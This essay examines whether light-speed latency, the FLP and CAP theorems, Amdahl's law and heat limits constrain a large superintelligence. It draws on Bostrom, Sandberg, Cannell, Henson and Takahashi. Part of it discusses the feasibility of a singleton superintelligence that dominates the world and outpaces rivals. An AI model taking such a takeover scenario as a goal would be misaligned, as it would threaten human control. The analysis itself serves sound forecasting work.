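# Whether Distributed-Computing Limits Meaningfully Constrain Superintelligence

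## What the question asks and which results it rests on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence, roughly, as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known and introduced much of the debate's vocabulary. Such a mind might well run on many computers at once. Its parts would then have to send each other messages, wait for answers, and cope when a machine or cable failed. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have been working out what groups of machines cannot do under these conditions, however well they are programmed.

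Some writers conclude from the limits of distributed computing that no artificial mind can be very large, very fast and united at the same time. Others reply that a sensible design (hierarchy, local autonomy, some slack in the schedule) makes these limits irrelevant to what such a mind can achieve. The answer matters to forecasters because two of the most discussed scenarios, a single AI that dominates the world and a very sudden rise to superintelligence, tend to assume a mind with all three properties.

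### Kinds of superintelligence, and the worlds they might produce

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a software copy of a human brain. Running at 10,000 times the biological rate, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the biological rate, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The speed-up factor is this multiple of the biological rate, so at a factor of 1,000 a mind has 1,000 seconds of thought in each second of clock time.

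A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. It need not be faster than humans at tasks they can already do.

Distributed-computing limits affect these forms unequally. A collective superintelligence consists of many parts that exchange messages. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists three resulting constraints: the task has to break into pieces that can run in parallel, the pieces have to communicate, and the group cannot complete a single unit of work as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. A speed superintelligence encounters distributed-computing limits only if it is too big, relative to its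 speed, to sit in one place. A quality superintelligence might be compact enough to avoid most of them, though nobody knows how much hardware one would need. Bostrom adds that each form could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even where their immediate strengths differ. If he is right, a limit that blocks one form does not by itself limit superintelligence as a whole.

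Three more of the debate's terms describe outcomes. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom allows that it "need not be monolithic" and may contain many independent agents with their own goals. In a multipolar outcome, several powerful agents coexist and none can dominate the rest. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the same series, gives Bostrom's bands for its speed, measured by how long the transition takes: decades or centuries is slow, months or years is moderate,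 and minutes to days is fast.

### Why a very large mind is a distributed system

A distributed system is a set of separate computing units that cooperate only by exchanging messages. Latency is the time a message takes to get from one part of the system to another. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a system as distributed if this latency "is not negligible compared to the time between events in a single process". So the faster the parts work, the less distance it takes to make a system distributed. By Lamport's criterion even a single computer can be a distributed system, with its processor, memory and input channels as the separate parts.

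The latency ratio, which Anders Sandberg writes as S, expresses Lamport's comparison as a number: the latency across a system divided by the time of one local processing step. If a machine performs a billion steps a second, light travels 30 centimetres in one step. A message therefore takes at least 330 steps to cross a 100-metre hall, and about 67 million to reach the opposite side of the Earth along the surface.

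A builder can avoid the problem by keeping the mind small, but only up to a point, as Sandberg (1999) explains in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. There are limits to how small a processing element can be and how fast it can switch. Above about 10^15 transitions a second, the energies involved start to break the chemical bonds that hold a molecular computer together. Beyond these limits, more computing power requires more elements working in parallel, and they take up more room. Packing them tightly shortens the delays but makes the waste heat harder to remove, while spreading them out does the reverse. Sandberg also calculates that a solid diamond computer could grow to a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's, before its own weight crushed it. Light would take about 65 milliseconds to cross such a body, during which an element switching at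 the molecular limit could complete about 65 trillion steps.

Faster hardware does not help with this and in one respect makes it worse. *Superintelligence 5* repeats Bostrom's estimate that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, while signals between them travel only about two million times faster. A machine the size of a brain would therefore have a latency ratio about five times a brain's, and a larger machine would have a higher ratio still. Sandberg (2018) makes the general point that computing power is still far from any fundamental limit, but communication speed has already reached its limit. Any further gain in processing speed will raise the ratio unless the machine shrinks in proportion.

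### No signal outruns light

The debate rests mainly on four results, and the speed-of-light limit on communication is the only one that is a law of nature. It follows from special relativity, without any assumptions about engineering, and applies to anything that carries information. It sets a minimum latency that a design can lower only by moving the parts closer together. Real networks have higher latency than this minimum because light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in a vacuum, and equipment along the way adds further delays.

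Jacob Cannell's essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes how signal delays would seem to a mind sped up a millionfold. Light would travel only 300 metres in each second the mind experienced, about the speed of a jetliner. The mind could hold a live conversation with others in the same building, but reaching a distant website would take a subjective day or two.

One reader, commenting under *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, objected that Cannell had conflated latency with bandwidth, the amount of data a channel carries per second. The objection is fair, because the speed of light delays the start of a message but does not limit how much data per second can follow.

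### The Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem

The other three results are mathematical theorems. They apply to all systems that meet their assumptions, and only to those, so the assumptions deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about AI that invoke "impossibility".

Consensus means that all working units agree on one value despite delays and failures. *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a University of Rochester lecture summary, lists three requirements: every correct unit eventually decides, all correct units decide on the same value, and some unit proposed that value. A standard example is the database commit, in which several machines have each handled part of a transaction and must either all install the result or all discard it.

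In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee this under the following conditions:

- Nothing bounds how long a message may take or how slowly a unit may run.
- The units have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs.
- No unit can tell whether another has died or is merely slow.
- Each unit behaves deterministically, with no coin-flipping.
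- At most one unit may crash, without warning.

The theorem is surprising because its remaining assumptions are generous. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Units can fail only by stopping, never by sending false messages. They have to agree on only a single bit, and the proof holds even if the requirement is just that at least one unit eventually decides.

For example, suppose three machines, A, B and C, agree to adopt the majority of their votes. A has voted 1, B has voted 0, and neither has heard from C. If C has crashed and they wait for its vote, they wait forever. They could instead give up after a while and fall back on 0. But C may only have been slow, and its vote for 1 may reach A just before A gives up and reach B just after B does. A then counts two votes to one and settles on 1, while B falls back on 0, so they disagree.

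Many cleverer rules would handle that particular accident, but the proof shows that no rule handles every accident. A system is undecided if both outcomes are still possible. Fischer and colleagues first show that some starting position must be undecided. If every start already fixed the outcome, there would be two starts that differed only in one machine's vote yet led to opposite results. But if that machine crashed before doing anything, the others could not tell the two starts apart and would have to reach the same result from both. Fischer and colleagues then show that an undecided system can always stay undecided, because for any waiting message there is some order of events in which it arrives and both outcomes remain possible. Repeating this step produces a run that goes on forever without a decision. No machine crashes in that run and every message arrives, yet the possibility of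 a crash is enough to prevent a decision.

The theorem therefore excludes little. Protocols exist that never produce disagreement, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that they will always finish. It gives no estimate of how often they fail to finish. The timing of the crash also matters. In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of the machines are working at the start and none crashes along the way. They also remark that such problems can still be "solved" in practice, under more realistic assumptions about timing or with looser requirements, and much of the later dispute concerns that remark.

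### The CAP theorem

The second theorem is about keeping shared data consistent across units. Strong consistency means that every unit sees the data as if there were a single up-to-date copy, so once a write has finished, every later read returns that value or a newer one. Availability means that every request reaching a working unit eventually gets a response. A partition is a break in communication that leaves parts of the system unable to reach each other.

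Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured in 2000 that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved this, now called the CAP theorem after the initials, two years later in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The proof can be illustrated with a mind split between Dublin and Singapore, where each half keeps a copy of a record that a certain valve is open. The cable between them fails, and then the Dublin half closes the valve and updates its copy. If the Singapore half is now asked about the valve, it can't tell whether Dublin has changed anything, because no message would have arrived in either case. It can answer "open", which is out of date and gives up strong consistency, or it can wait until the cable works again, which gives up availability.

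Gilbert and Lynch's theorem and the Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorem rest on different assumptions, which people who cite the two together tend to miss. Gilbert and Lynch allow the network to lose any number of messages, whereas Fischer and colleagues assume that every message arrives. The 1985 theorem also depends on the absence of clocks, but Gilbert and Lynch prove a second version of theirs in which every unit has a timer and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost, and the conflict remains. It arises only while messages are being lost, so a system with timers can return current data whenever the network is delivering every message and stale data only when it is not.

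Brewer himself, in *CAP Twelve Years Later*, called the popular "2 of 3" summary misleading because it oversimplifies the trade-offs. One common compromise is eventual consistency, which guarantees only that copies of the data will match once updates stop and messages arrive. Web caches work in roughly the same way, returning data immediately even though it is sometimes old.

### Amdahl's law

The last result needs no failures and no lost messages. Some steps in a task have to wait for others, and the share of the work made up of such steps is its serial fraction. If p is the share that can run in parallel and s is the number of processors, then

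speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, the term p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). Further processors stop making much difference surprisingly early:

| Processors | Speed-up, p = 0.95 | Speed-up, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.998 |
| no limit | 20 | 2 |

*Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper, does not contain the formula now known as Amdahl's law. Amdahl was defending single fast computers, the business of his employer IBM, against enthusiasts for wiring many together. He observed that "data management housekeeping" took up 40% of the instructions in real workloads and appeared to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was most unlikely to cut it to a third, and he concluded that parallel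 hardware could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate. Guihai Chen, who retyped the paper, points out that later writers turned this verbal argument into the equation.

The equation implicitly assumes that the task has a fixed size, that the parallel part divides perfectly among the processors, and that communication between them adds no overhead. The last assumption makes parallel machines look faster than they are. Amdahl himself estimated that two processors sharing a memory would deliver about 1.8 times the performance of one, because they would interfere with each other. Assuming a fixed task size has the opposite effect, since people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, a point that critics of the law have stressed.

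Amdahl's law sets a ceiling that is a multiple of the speed of one processor. A task with p = 0.5 gains at most a factor of two from extra machines, but if each machine becomes a thousand times faster, the whole task runs a thousand times faster. The law therefore limits how much a mind can gain by spreading across more machines, but not how fast each machine can run.

### Unity, speed and capability

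Arguments in this area often start from one of these results and draw a conclusion about "what a superintelligence could do". That phrase can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

One claim is that the limits cap how large a mind can grow and still be one thing. Keith Henson makes this claim in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He calculates that a mind sped up a million-fold would wait 2,169 subjective years for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit, and he doubts that anything so slow to respond could be a single polity. The figure seems wrong, because light makes that round trip in about 33 minutes, or some 63 subjective years at that speed-up. The correction weakens his doubt but doesn't remove it, since 63 years is still a long time for one part of a mind to wait for another to reply.

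But "one thing" could mean having shared state or having shared goals. Parts of a mind have shared state when they all hold the same current information, and shared goals when they all pursue the same ends, whatever each of them knows. Slow signals and the two theorems apply directly to shared state. In the example, the Singapore half of the mind had an outdated belief about a valve, but nothing gave it different goals from the Dublin half.

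A separate claim is that the limits cap speed. The speed of light sets a minimum time for any reaction that requires the whole mind, and Amdahl's law sets a minimum time for any fixed task with a serial part. Neither prevents a local part of the mind from reacting as quickly as its own hardware allows.

The boldest claim is that the limits cap capability, meaning the problems a mind can solve and the ends it can bring about. None of the four results contains a quantity that corresponds to capability, so the claim needs a further premise, such as that the tasks that matter require the whole mind's attention within a short deadline. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example that counts against assuming this. Target makes decisions slowly as an organisation, but when someone steals chewing gum from one of its shops, an employee can step in as fast as any individual could. This is possible because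 the company decided months or years earlier to put an employee there with instructions.

Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture on the dangers of AI, doubted that raw speed has much to do with intelligence, because speed "can always be ramped up with enough parallelism". Amdahl's law contradicts this claim about parallelism for any task with a serial part, but the doubt is still sound because reaching a poor answer sooner does not make a mind more able.

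The two camps mostly accept the theorems as mathematics but disagree about what to add to them. They disagree about whether the theorems' assumptions describe real machines, which have clocks, can generate random numbers, and run on networks that usually deliver messages. They also disagree about p, the fraction of thinking that can be done in parallel. If p is close to 1 for the kinds of thought that matter, Amdahl's ceiling is too high to be a practical constraint. With p nearer a half, even a planet full of processors could speed up any one line of thought only about twofold. Finally, they disagree about whether parts that have lost contact with each other are still one agent as long as they share the same goals, which do not appear in any of the proofs.

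## The case that delay and agreement limit a large, fast mind

People who think the limits matter usually think that sharing state is what makes a mind's parts a single mind. On this view, a decision by the whole mind has to wait for signals from its most distant part. The wait is longer in a bigger mind, and in a faster mind the parts change more during the wait, so they have more to catch up on when the signals arrive.

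### How far a mind can stretch

The latency ratio puts this into numbers:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

For the human brain, Sandberg assumes a length of 0.1 metres, nerve signals travelling at 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond. This makes S about 1, meaning that a signal crosses the brain in roughly the time a neuron needs for one cycle. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg widens the estimate to between 0.1 and 10.

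The brain as a whole is slower than its neurons, and Sandberg estimates that it takes hundreds of milliseconds to act as a unit. Light covers 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so he concludes that a human-like mind running on computers at human speed could extend about that far before delay slowed it down. That is more than twice the Earth's diameter, so the parts of such a mind could be almost anywhere on the planet. But the span shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up, to 30 kilometres at 1,000 times human speed and 30 metres at a million times.

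The later post derives a more general size limit. Light takes 2R/c to cross the diameter of a spherical machine of radius R, where c is the speed of light. If a signal has to get from one side to the other within a single step lasting time t, then 2R/c must be less than t, so R < ct/2. If one part has to send a request to the far side and get an answer within the step, the round trip takes twice as long, so R < ct/4.

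| Step time | Greatest radius, one-way signal | Greatest radius, request and answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 75 km |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 75 m |
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |

A machine nearly as big as the Earth could therefore take about 25 fully synchronised steps a second. Signals in real networks are slower, so a machine using them would have to be smaller to reach the same rate.

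The size limit depends on what counts as a step. The last row applies to a machine whose every part must be up to date at every tick of a one-gigahertz clock, and nobody has shown that thinking requires this. If the same machine had to reach agreement as a whole only ten times a second, its radius could be 15,000 kilometres. Sandberg himself thinks that a hierarchy of faster and slower parts could keep a much larger mind united. The limit rests on solid physics, but applying it to a mind requires a separate argument about how often the mind has to act as a whole.

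### Faster thought makes light slower

Cannell's essay describes the same proportion from the point of view of the fast mind, to which light seems to slow to the speed of a jetliner. A message to the far side of the Earth travels 20,000 kilometres along the surface. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a question and its answer take about 200 milliseconds. The table shows how long that wait would feel, alongside the span that follows from Sandberg's 30,000 kilometres.

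| Speed-up factor | Distance light travels in one subjective second | Subjective wait for a reply from the far side | Span of a human-like mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 km | 0.2 seconds | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 300 km | about 3 minutes | 30 km |
| 1 million | 300 m | 2.3 days | 30 m |
| 1 billion | 30 cm | about 6 years | 3 cm |

Two of Cannell's figures are ten times too large. At a billion-fold speed-up, light moves 30 centimetres per subjective second, not 300, and it covers 3 millimetres in one cycle of a 100-gigahertz processor, not 3 centimetres. The corrections strengthen his argument. He reasoned that a mind this fast could make integrated decisions only if its core fitted inside a desktop computer case, perhaps with a larger and slower store of knowledge elsewhere. With the right figures, light would take more than a subjective second to cross such a case, and the core would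 have to be closer to the size of a walnut.

Speeding up a mind also reduces its bandwidth per subjective second. Cannell points out that to a mind sped up a million-fold, the fastest network links of his day would feel like old dial-up modems. According to an old networking joke that Sandberg credits to David Clark, money can cure bandwidth problems, but "you can't bribe God" to fix latency.

Cannell's larger claim, argued from history, is that delay on this scale breaks up minds and cultures. He compares the time a message takes with the time of a basic step of thought, about a millisecond for a neuron. When messengers needed months to cross a continent, the ratio was above a billion. Each place produced new ideas and habits faster than it could pass them on, so dialects grew into separate languages and cultures split. Modern networks have cut the ratio to a few hundred, and Cannell thinks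 cultures have begun to converge as a result. A million-fold speed-up in thought would raise the ratio back to about 10^8, and a billion-fold one to about 10^11, which he likens to prehistoric conditions. He expects accelerated minds to drift apart in the same way and doubts that any single power could hold them together.

Historical examples fit the billion-fold case better than the million-fold one. In the million-fold case, a reply takes 2.3 subjective days, far less than the weeks the Roman post needed to cross the empire. Cannell compares the million-fold world to that empire, which nevertheless lasted for centuries. In the billion-fold case, a reply takes six subjective years, twice as long as Magellan's expedition was out of touch with Spain. All of Cannell's examples also concern populations of different people, who had different interests even before distance separated them, so they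 are weaker evidence about a mind whose parts start out identical.

Henson doubts that a large mind could stay united, because it could hardly "be of one mind" if much of it did not know the current situation. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he works out what this would mean for a community of uploaded humans, people who run as software. He assumes that conversation becomes awkward once a reply takes more than two subjective seconds. At a million-fold speed-up, all the speakers must therefore be within 300 metres of one another. If each mind needs hardware the size of a coffee cup, and the hardware covers a sphere 300 metres across in a single layer so that water can cool it, the community holds about 28 million people.

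Each further tenfold speed-up divides the diameter by ten and the surface area by a hundred, so at a speed-up of a hundred million the community shrinks to 2,800. Some of Henson's other delays are about double what they should be (a reply from the Moon would take one subjective month, not two), but his figure of 300 metres is right. That limit applies to live conversation, however, and a community willing to write letters could be much larger.

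Henson also argues that people would want to live like this because thinking faster than others brings status and advantage. Each person would speed up to keep pace with the rest until everyone reached the limit of the hardware. His argument therefore relies on competition as much as on physics.

### Why an agent might be unable to wait

Competition also does much of the work in the most careful version of the case, which comes from Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, lists six constraints that could decide what kind of AI future arrives. The last of them, locality, amounts to this argument:

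1. No signal outruns light, so the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how quickly it can respond as a whole.
2. A decision that draws on everything the agent knows has to combine information from all of those elements.
3. The agent has rivals. To gain an advantage it must predict their actions and respond in time, which gives it a deadline, T.
4. Within T, the agent can use only the computing power whose results can reach it before the deadline.
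5. It could station copies of itself in distant places beforehand. But if the copies are to decide on the basis of the same information, they have to replicate that information among themselves, and then the CAP and Fischer-Lynch-Paterson theorems apply.
6. So an agent cannot keep raising the computing power it can use within T by adding machines or copies.

Takahashi supports the second premise with integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness which holds that an experience is unified only if the parts of the system share enough information. The argument doesn't need the theory, because any decision that depends on distant data has to wait for that data, whether or not the system is conscious.

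Financial markets provide a real example of the third premise. Henson's article quotes a talk by Kevin Slavin about trading firms that hollowed out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be close to where internet cables enter the city. An algorithm five microseconds behind its rivals loses the trade. Light can travel 750 metres and back in five microseconds, so an algorithm with that deadline can't get an answer from any machine farther away, however powerful that machine is.

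The fourth premise implies that usable computing power falls steeply as the deadline, T, shortens. If machines fill space evenly, the number within reach grows with the cube of T, so halving the deadline leaves an eighth of the hardware. If they are spread over the ground, the number grows with the square of T, and halving the deadline leaves a quarter. But an agent with a full second can reach every computer on Earth, so locality does not reduce the hardware it can use.

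Takahashi makes a large concession about the fifth premise when he writes that an agent can often avoid the difficulties in the two theorems by waiting long enough for a failed part to recover. In his view, the theorems show that there is an upper limit to the response speed a distributed system can guarantee. Even this slightly overstates what the theorems show, because neither gives a figure in seconds. Any actual limit on response speed has to come from the distance signals travel and the time repairs take.

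Takahashi also makes an observation that weakens the argument further: many prediction problems become harder so quickly that extra computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. He infers that an agent needs an overwhelming lead to be sure of beating its rivals, but the observation also means that an agent loses little foresight when it has to leave out its distant machines. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times the computing power, an agent limited to an eighth of its hardware loses less than one move.

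Takahashi applies the locality constraint to the writer Vernor Vinge's old idea that computer networks might one day "wake up" as a superintelligence. He thinks such a mind would respond too slowly to be much good at predicting and steering events. But a message crosses the internet and returns in 200 or 300 milliseconds, which is close to a human reaction time, so the delay would be only a slight handicap against people, though a severe one against much faster rivals. Takahashi's argument therefore links delay to capability only in contests that require responses faster than the network can provide, which excludes spending a month on a new drug or a military plan.

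### Heat and wiring

Waste heat limits how compact a builder can make a mind, because a machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose a sphere gives off P watts in each cubic metre and cools by radiation alone, at temperature θ. Heat produced and heat lost balance when (4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σθ⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and so the greatest radius is

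R = 3σθ⁴/P

In a later post, Sandberg works this out for a machine at 3,600 kelvin, about the highest temperature at which any molecular material stays solid. If the machine produced as much heat per unit volume as present-day processors, which he puts at 100 watts per cubic centimetre, its radius could be at most 29 centimetres. At the much lower heat output of a human brain, the radius could reach 2 kilometres. These figures are generous, because few computers would survive such heat. At the 1,000 kelvin Sandberg assumed in his 1999 paper, each radius would be about 170 times smaller.

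One remedy is to run the hardware more slowly. Sandberg considers a design using quantum dots, tiny structures that could switch with little energy, and finds that its radius is limited to about 470 metres at full speed. Slowing operations to about 3% of that speed cuts heat output per cubic metre to a thousandth and allows a radius of 470 kilometres. The slower machine does some 30 million times more computing in total because it is so much larger. But its latency ratio is about 30 times higher, and the number of separate blocks that can each stay in step internally rises about 30,000-fold. A builder who cares only about total computing power would therefore choose the slower, less unified machine.

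Pumping coolant through the interior also helps, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the paths between processors. In Sandberg's model, a full-speed quantum-dot machine with a radius of one kilometre would have well under 1% of its volume left for computing. Slowing it to 3% of full speed raises that share to 86%.

The post leaves out wiring, which Sandberg covered in the 1999 paper using an imaginary planet-sized computer called Zeus. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres across, so light can cross one in a single picosecond step. Each node has about a hundred links, and only 1% of these go to distant nodes. Even so, the links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick over an interior packed with optical cable. The imbalance grows with size, because the volume of the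 nodes increases with the cube of the radius and the volume of the long links increases with the fourth power. Zeus as a whole has a latency ratio of about 4 × 10^10.

Data-centre engineers already face a small version of this problem. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which announces a new AI data centre near Atlanta, calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck". The company uses liquid cooling to fit about 140 kilowatts of equipment into each rack, and it built on two storeys to shorten the cables, which can run vertically as well as horizontally. But large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any one site, so Microsoft has connected Atlanta by dedicated fibre to a sister site in Wisconsin and to older data centres. The announcement is publicity, but Microsoft probably wouldn't have designed a building around cable lengths if a few metres made no difference.

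The extreme case is a "Dyson Mind", a hypothetical intelligence made up of a swarm of computers that collect energy around a star or a giant black hole. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting where about 25 researchers discussed how astronomers might detect one. Messages would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a star like the Sun, but days to years to cross one around a giant black hole, partly because heat would keep the computers far from the black hole. If a black hole of a million solar masses is swallowing matter as fast as it can, a computer has to stay more than three light-years away to remain at room temperature. Near a quieter one, like the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, it could come within about 14 light-hours.

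As a swarm spreads out, it collects more power, but messages take longer to cross it. Curtis and colleagues suggest that latency may matter more than available power in deciding whether a Dyson Mind works as a single intelligence or as a looser federation of smaller ones. For very large datasets, sending storage media into orbit might work better than transmitting by radio, even if delivery took thousands of years. The report also includes the opposite view, that a coherent mind may have no maximum size as long as its organisation adapts to longer delays. The report is informed speculation, and the participants could not test either view.

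### How realistic a million-fold speed-up is

The most dramatic figures in this case assume speed-ups of a million times or more, which come from comparing components. Henson, for instance, puts the brain's effective clock rate at about 200 hertz and notes that a 200-megahertz processor, slow by modern standards, ticks a million times faster. But a thought takes many operations, and a processor that has to simulate billions of connections with a limited number of circuits loses most of its advantage in clock speed.

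Cannell later stressed this point himself in exchanges with readers. He argued that a graphics processor (GPU) performs about as many calculations a second as a brain but has roughly a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth. Running one brain-sized network would therefore take about a thousand GPUs. They could run about a thousand copies of the same mind at once, each at roughly human speed, but could not run one copy a thousand times faster. A million GPUs would give a million copies. Cannell still expected large speed-ups eventually, but only from hardware built more like a brain, with memory and processing in the same place. His estimate makes a world of very many human-speed minds more likely in the near term than the world of his earlier essay, and signal delays across the Earth would matter little to minds at that speed.

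In a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one reader tried to estimate how much hardware a million-fold speed-up might need. The reader imagined a chip with a separate circuit for each of the 175 billion weights, or adjustable numbers, attributed to the language model GPT-3.5. At the clock rate of Nvidia's H100 processor, the chip would run one to two million times faster than a brain but need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100.

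That comes to some 250 square metres of silicon. If each chip's worth drew 700 watts, as an H100 usually does, the silicon would consume more than 200 megawatts. Even at the density of Microsoft's racks, it would fill about 1,500 racks, in a hall perhaps 60 metres across. A human-like mind at a million-fold speed-up should span no more than about 30 metres, so this one would be too big to act as a whole at full speed. Better chips would shrink it, while a mind that needed more weights than GPT-3.5 would be larger.

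Delay between chips already affects how fast a language model can run. A model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and each token depends on those before it. Splitting the model across more chips shortens the time spent reading its weights from memory, but the chips then have to pool their results several times in each layer of the network. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, captures the trade-off in a simple formula:

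time per token = 2Lrh(√N − 1) + M/(NB)

Here L is the number of layers, r the number of times the chips pool results in each layer, h the delay for one hop between chips, N the number of chips, M the size of the model in bytes, and B the rate at which one chip reads its memory. Adding chips increases the first term and decreases the second, so there is a best number of chips even if cost doesn't matter.

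For a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, running on H100s with four poolings per layer and Erdil's figure of one microsecond per hop, the formula gives a best number of about 26 chips and a speed of about 240 tokens a second. With 100 chips the speed drops to about 160. The formula is crude, and at larger sizes engineers would connect the chips in a more efficient pattern. Most of the delay comes from equipment and software that engineers can improve, since light travels 300 metres in a microsecond and the chips may be only a few metres apart.

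Measured speed-ups are far below a million-fold. According to *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a typical large language model took about half a second to begin its reply, so it could react once or twice a second, while people in conversation switch five to ten times a second. Once a reply has started, the model is faster. Erdil cites top speeds in 2024 of 150 to 400 tokens a second for two widely used open models, perhaps 50 to 100 times as fast as a person talks, though producing tokens is only a rough proxy for thinking. At a speed-up of 100, a reply from the far side of the Earth would take 20 subjective seconds, and a human-like mind could span about 300 kilometres, compared with the roughly 1,000 kilometres between Microsoft's sites in Georgia and Wisconsin.

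## The case that hierarchy, local autonomy and slack remove the limit

The 300-kilometre limit on a mind running at 100 times human speed applies only if the mind must act as a whole about as often, relative to its speed, as a human brain does. People who doubt that the limits matter reply that a sensibly organised mind would seldom need to. Its designers could leave most decisions to local parts, send only summaries over long distances, and plan the work so that little of it waits for a reply.

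### Faster and slower levels

Sandberg, whose figures supply much of the case for the limits, also suggests a way round them. He argues that people can react quickly, even though their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems do most of the basic processing quickly and often manage perception and behaviour on their own. Higher-level systems, each made up of many lower ones, work more slowly and intervene when the lower ones need regulating. People tend to take conscious credit for actions that lower levels performed several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them.

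A larger mind could have more levels. Suppose one covers the Earth, and its lowest level consists of machine halls 30 metres across. Light crosses a hall in 100 nanoseconds, so the machines in it could act together up to ten million times a second. Halls spread over a city 30 kilometres wide could act together up to 10,000 times a second. A signal in glass fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the planet, so the top level could act about ten times a second. Each hall would handle the work that concerned it alone. The city level would step in when several halls needed one another's results, and the planetary level only when cities' actions conflicted or the overall plan had to change.

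Sandberg argues that a slow top level would hardly impair such a mind, because lower levels would do most of the work. The top level would even feel as if it were acting in real time. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* he applies the same idea to a civilisation of very fast minds. The outside world might seem frozen to each member but might seem to move at a convenient pace to the civilisation as a whole.

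Sandberg offers the extra levels as a conjecture, and the brain supports it only over a modest range of speeds. A brain's top level is a few hundred times slower than its neurons, whereas the planet-sized Zeus as a whole would be about 30 billion times slower than a single node. A company that uses gigahertz processors and sets an annual budget covers an even wider range, so such hierarchies can function, though few people would call the company one mind.

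His evidence for unity is weaker. He points out that people experience themselves as single minds despite the delays in their brains, and even after surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two hemispheres. But by his own account the conscious mind is often wrong about what it did, so its sense of unity is poor evidence of how much information its parts share.

### Near-decomposability

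A hierarchy saves time only if most of the work can stay local. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why this might be so. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its modules are weak, though not negligible, compared with the links inside them.

He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will nearly match, while the rooms may still differ widely. After a few days the whole building will be at almost the same temperature. In a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers form one block per room, and every number outside the blocks is zero or very small.

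Each module behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods the others affect it only in aggregate. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest of the process. A large mind with this structure could run most of its steps without distant messages, and its distant modules would need only occasional summaries from one another. Zeus has the same structure, and its few long links make it a "small-world" network, in which a short chain of links connects any two nodes.

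Simon also gives a reason to expect complex systems to have this structure. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts and face a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption each time they add a part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and combines them, so an interruption loses him only a little work. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Systems that form from stable parts therefore have time to evolve, and engineers have a similar reason to build in modules. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper, applies his scheme to groups of AI agents, with fast and slow levels both within and among the agents.

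However, Simon himself writes that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although many natural ones are. He finds that an economy mostly is, because the price of one good depends mainly on a few others, but he makes an exception for consumption, which is strongly linked to almost everything. A mind might contain a similar exception, such as a memory or a set of current plans that every module repeatedly reads.

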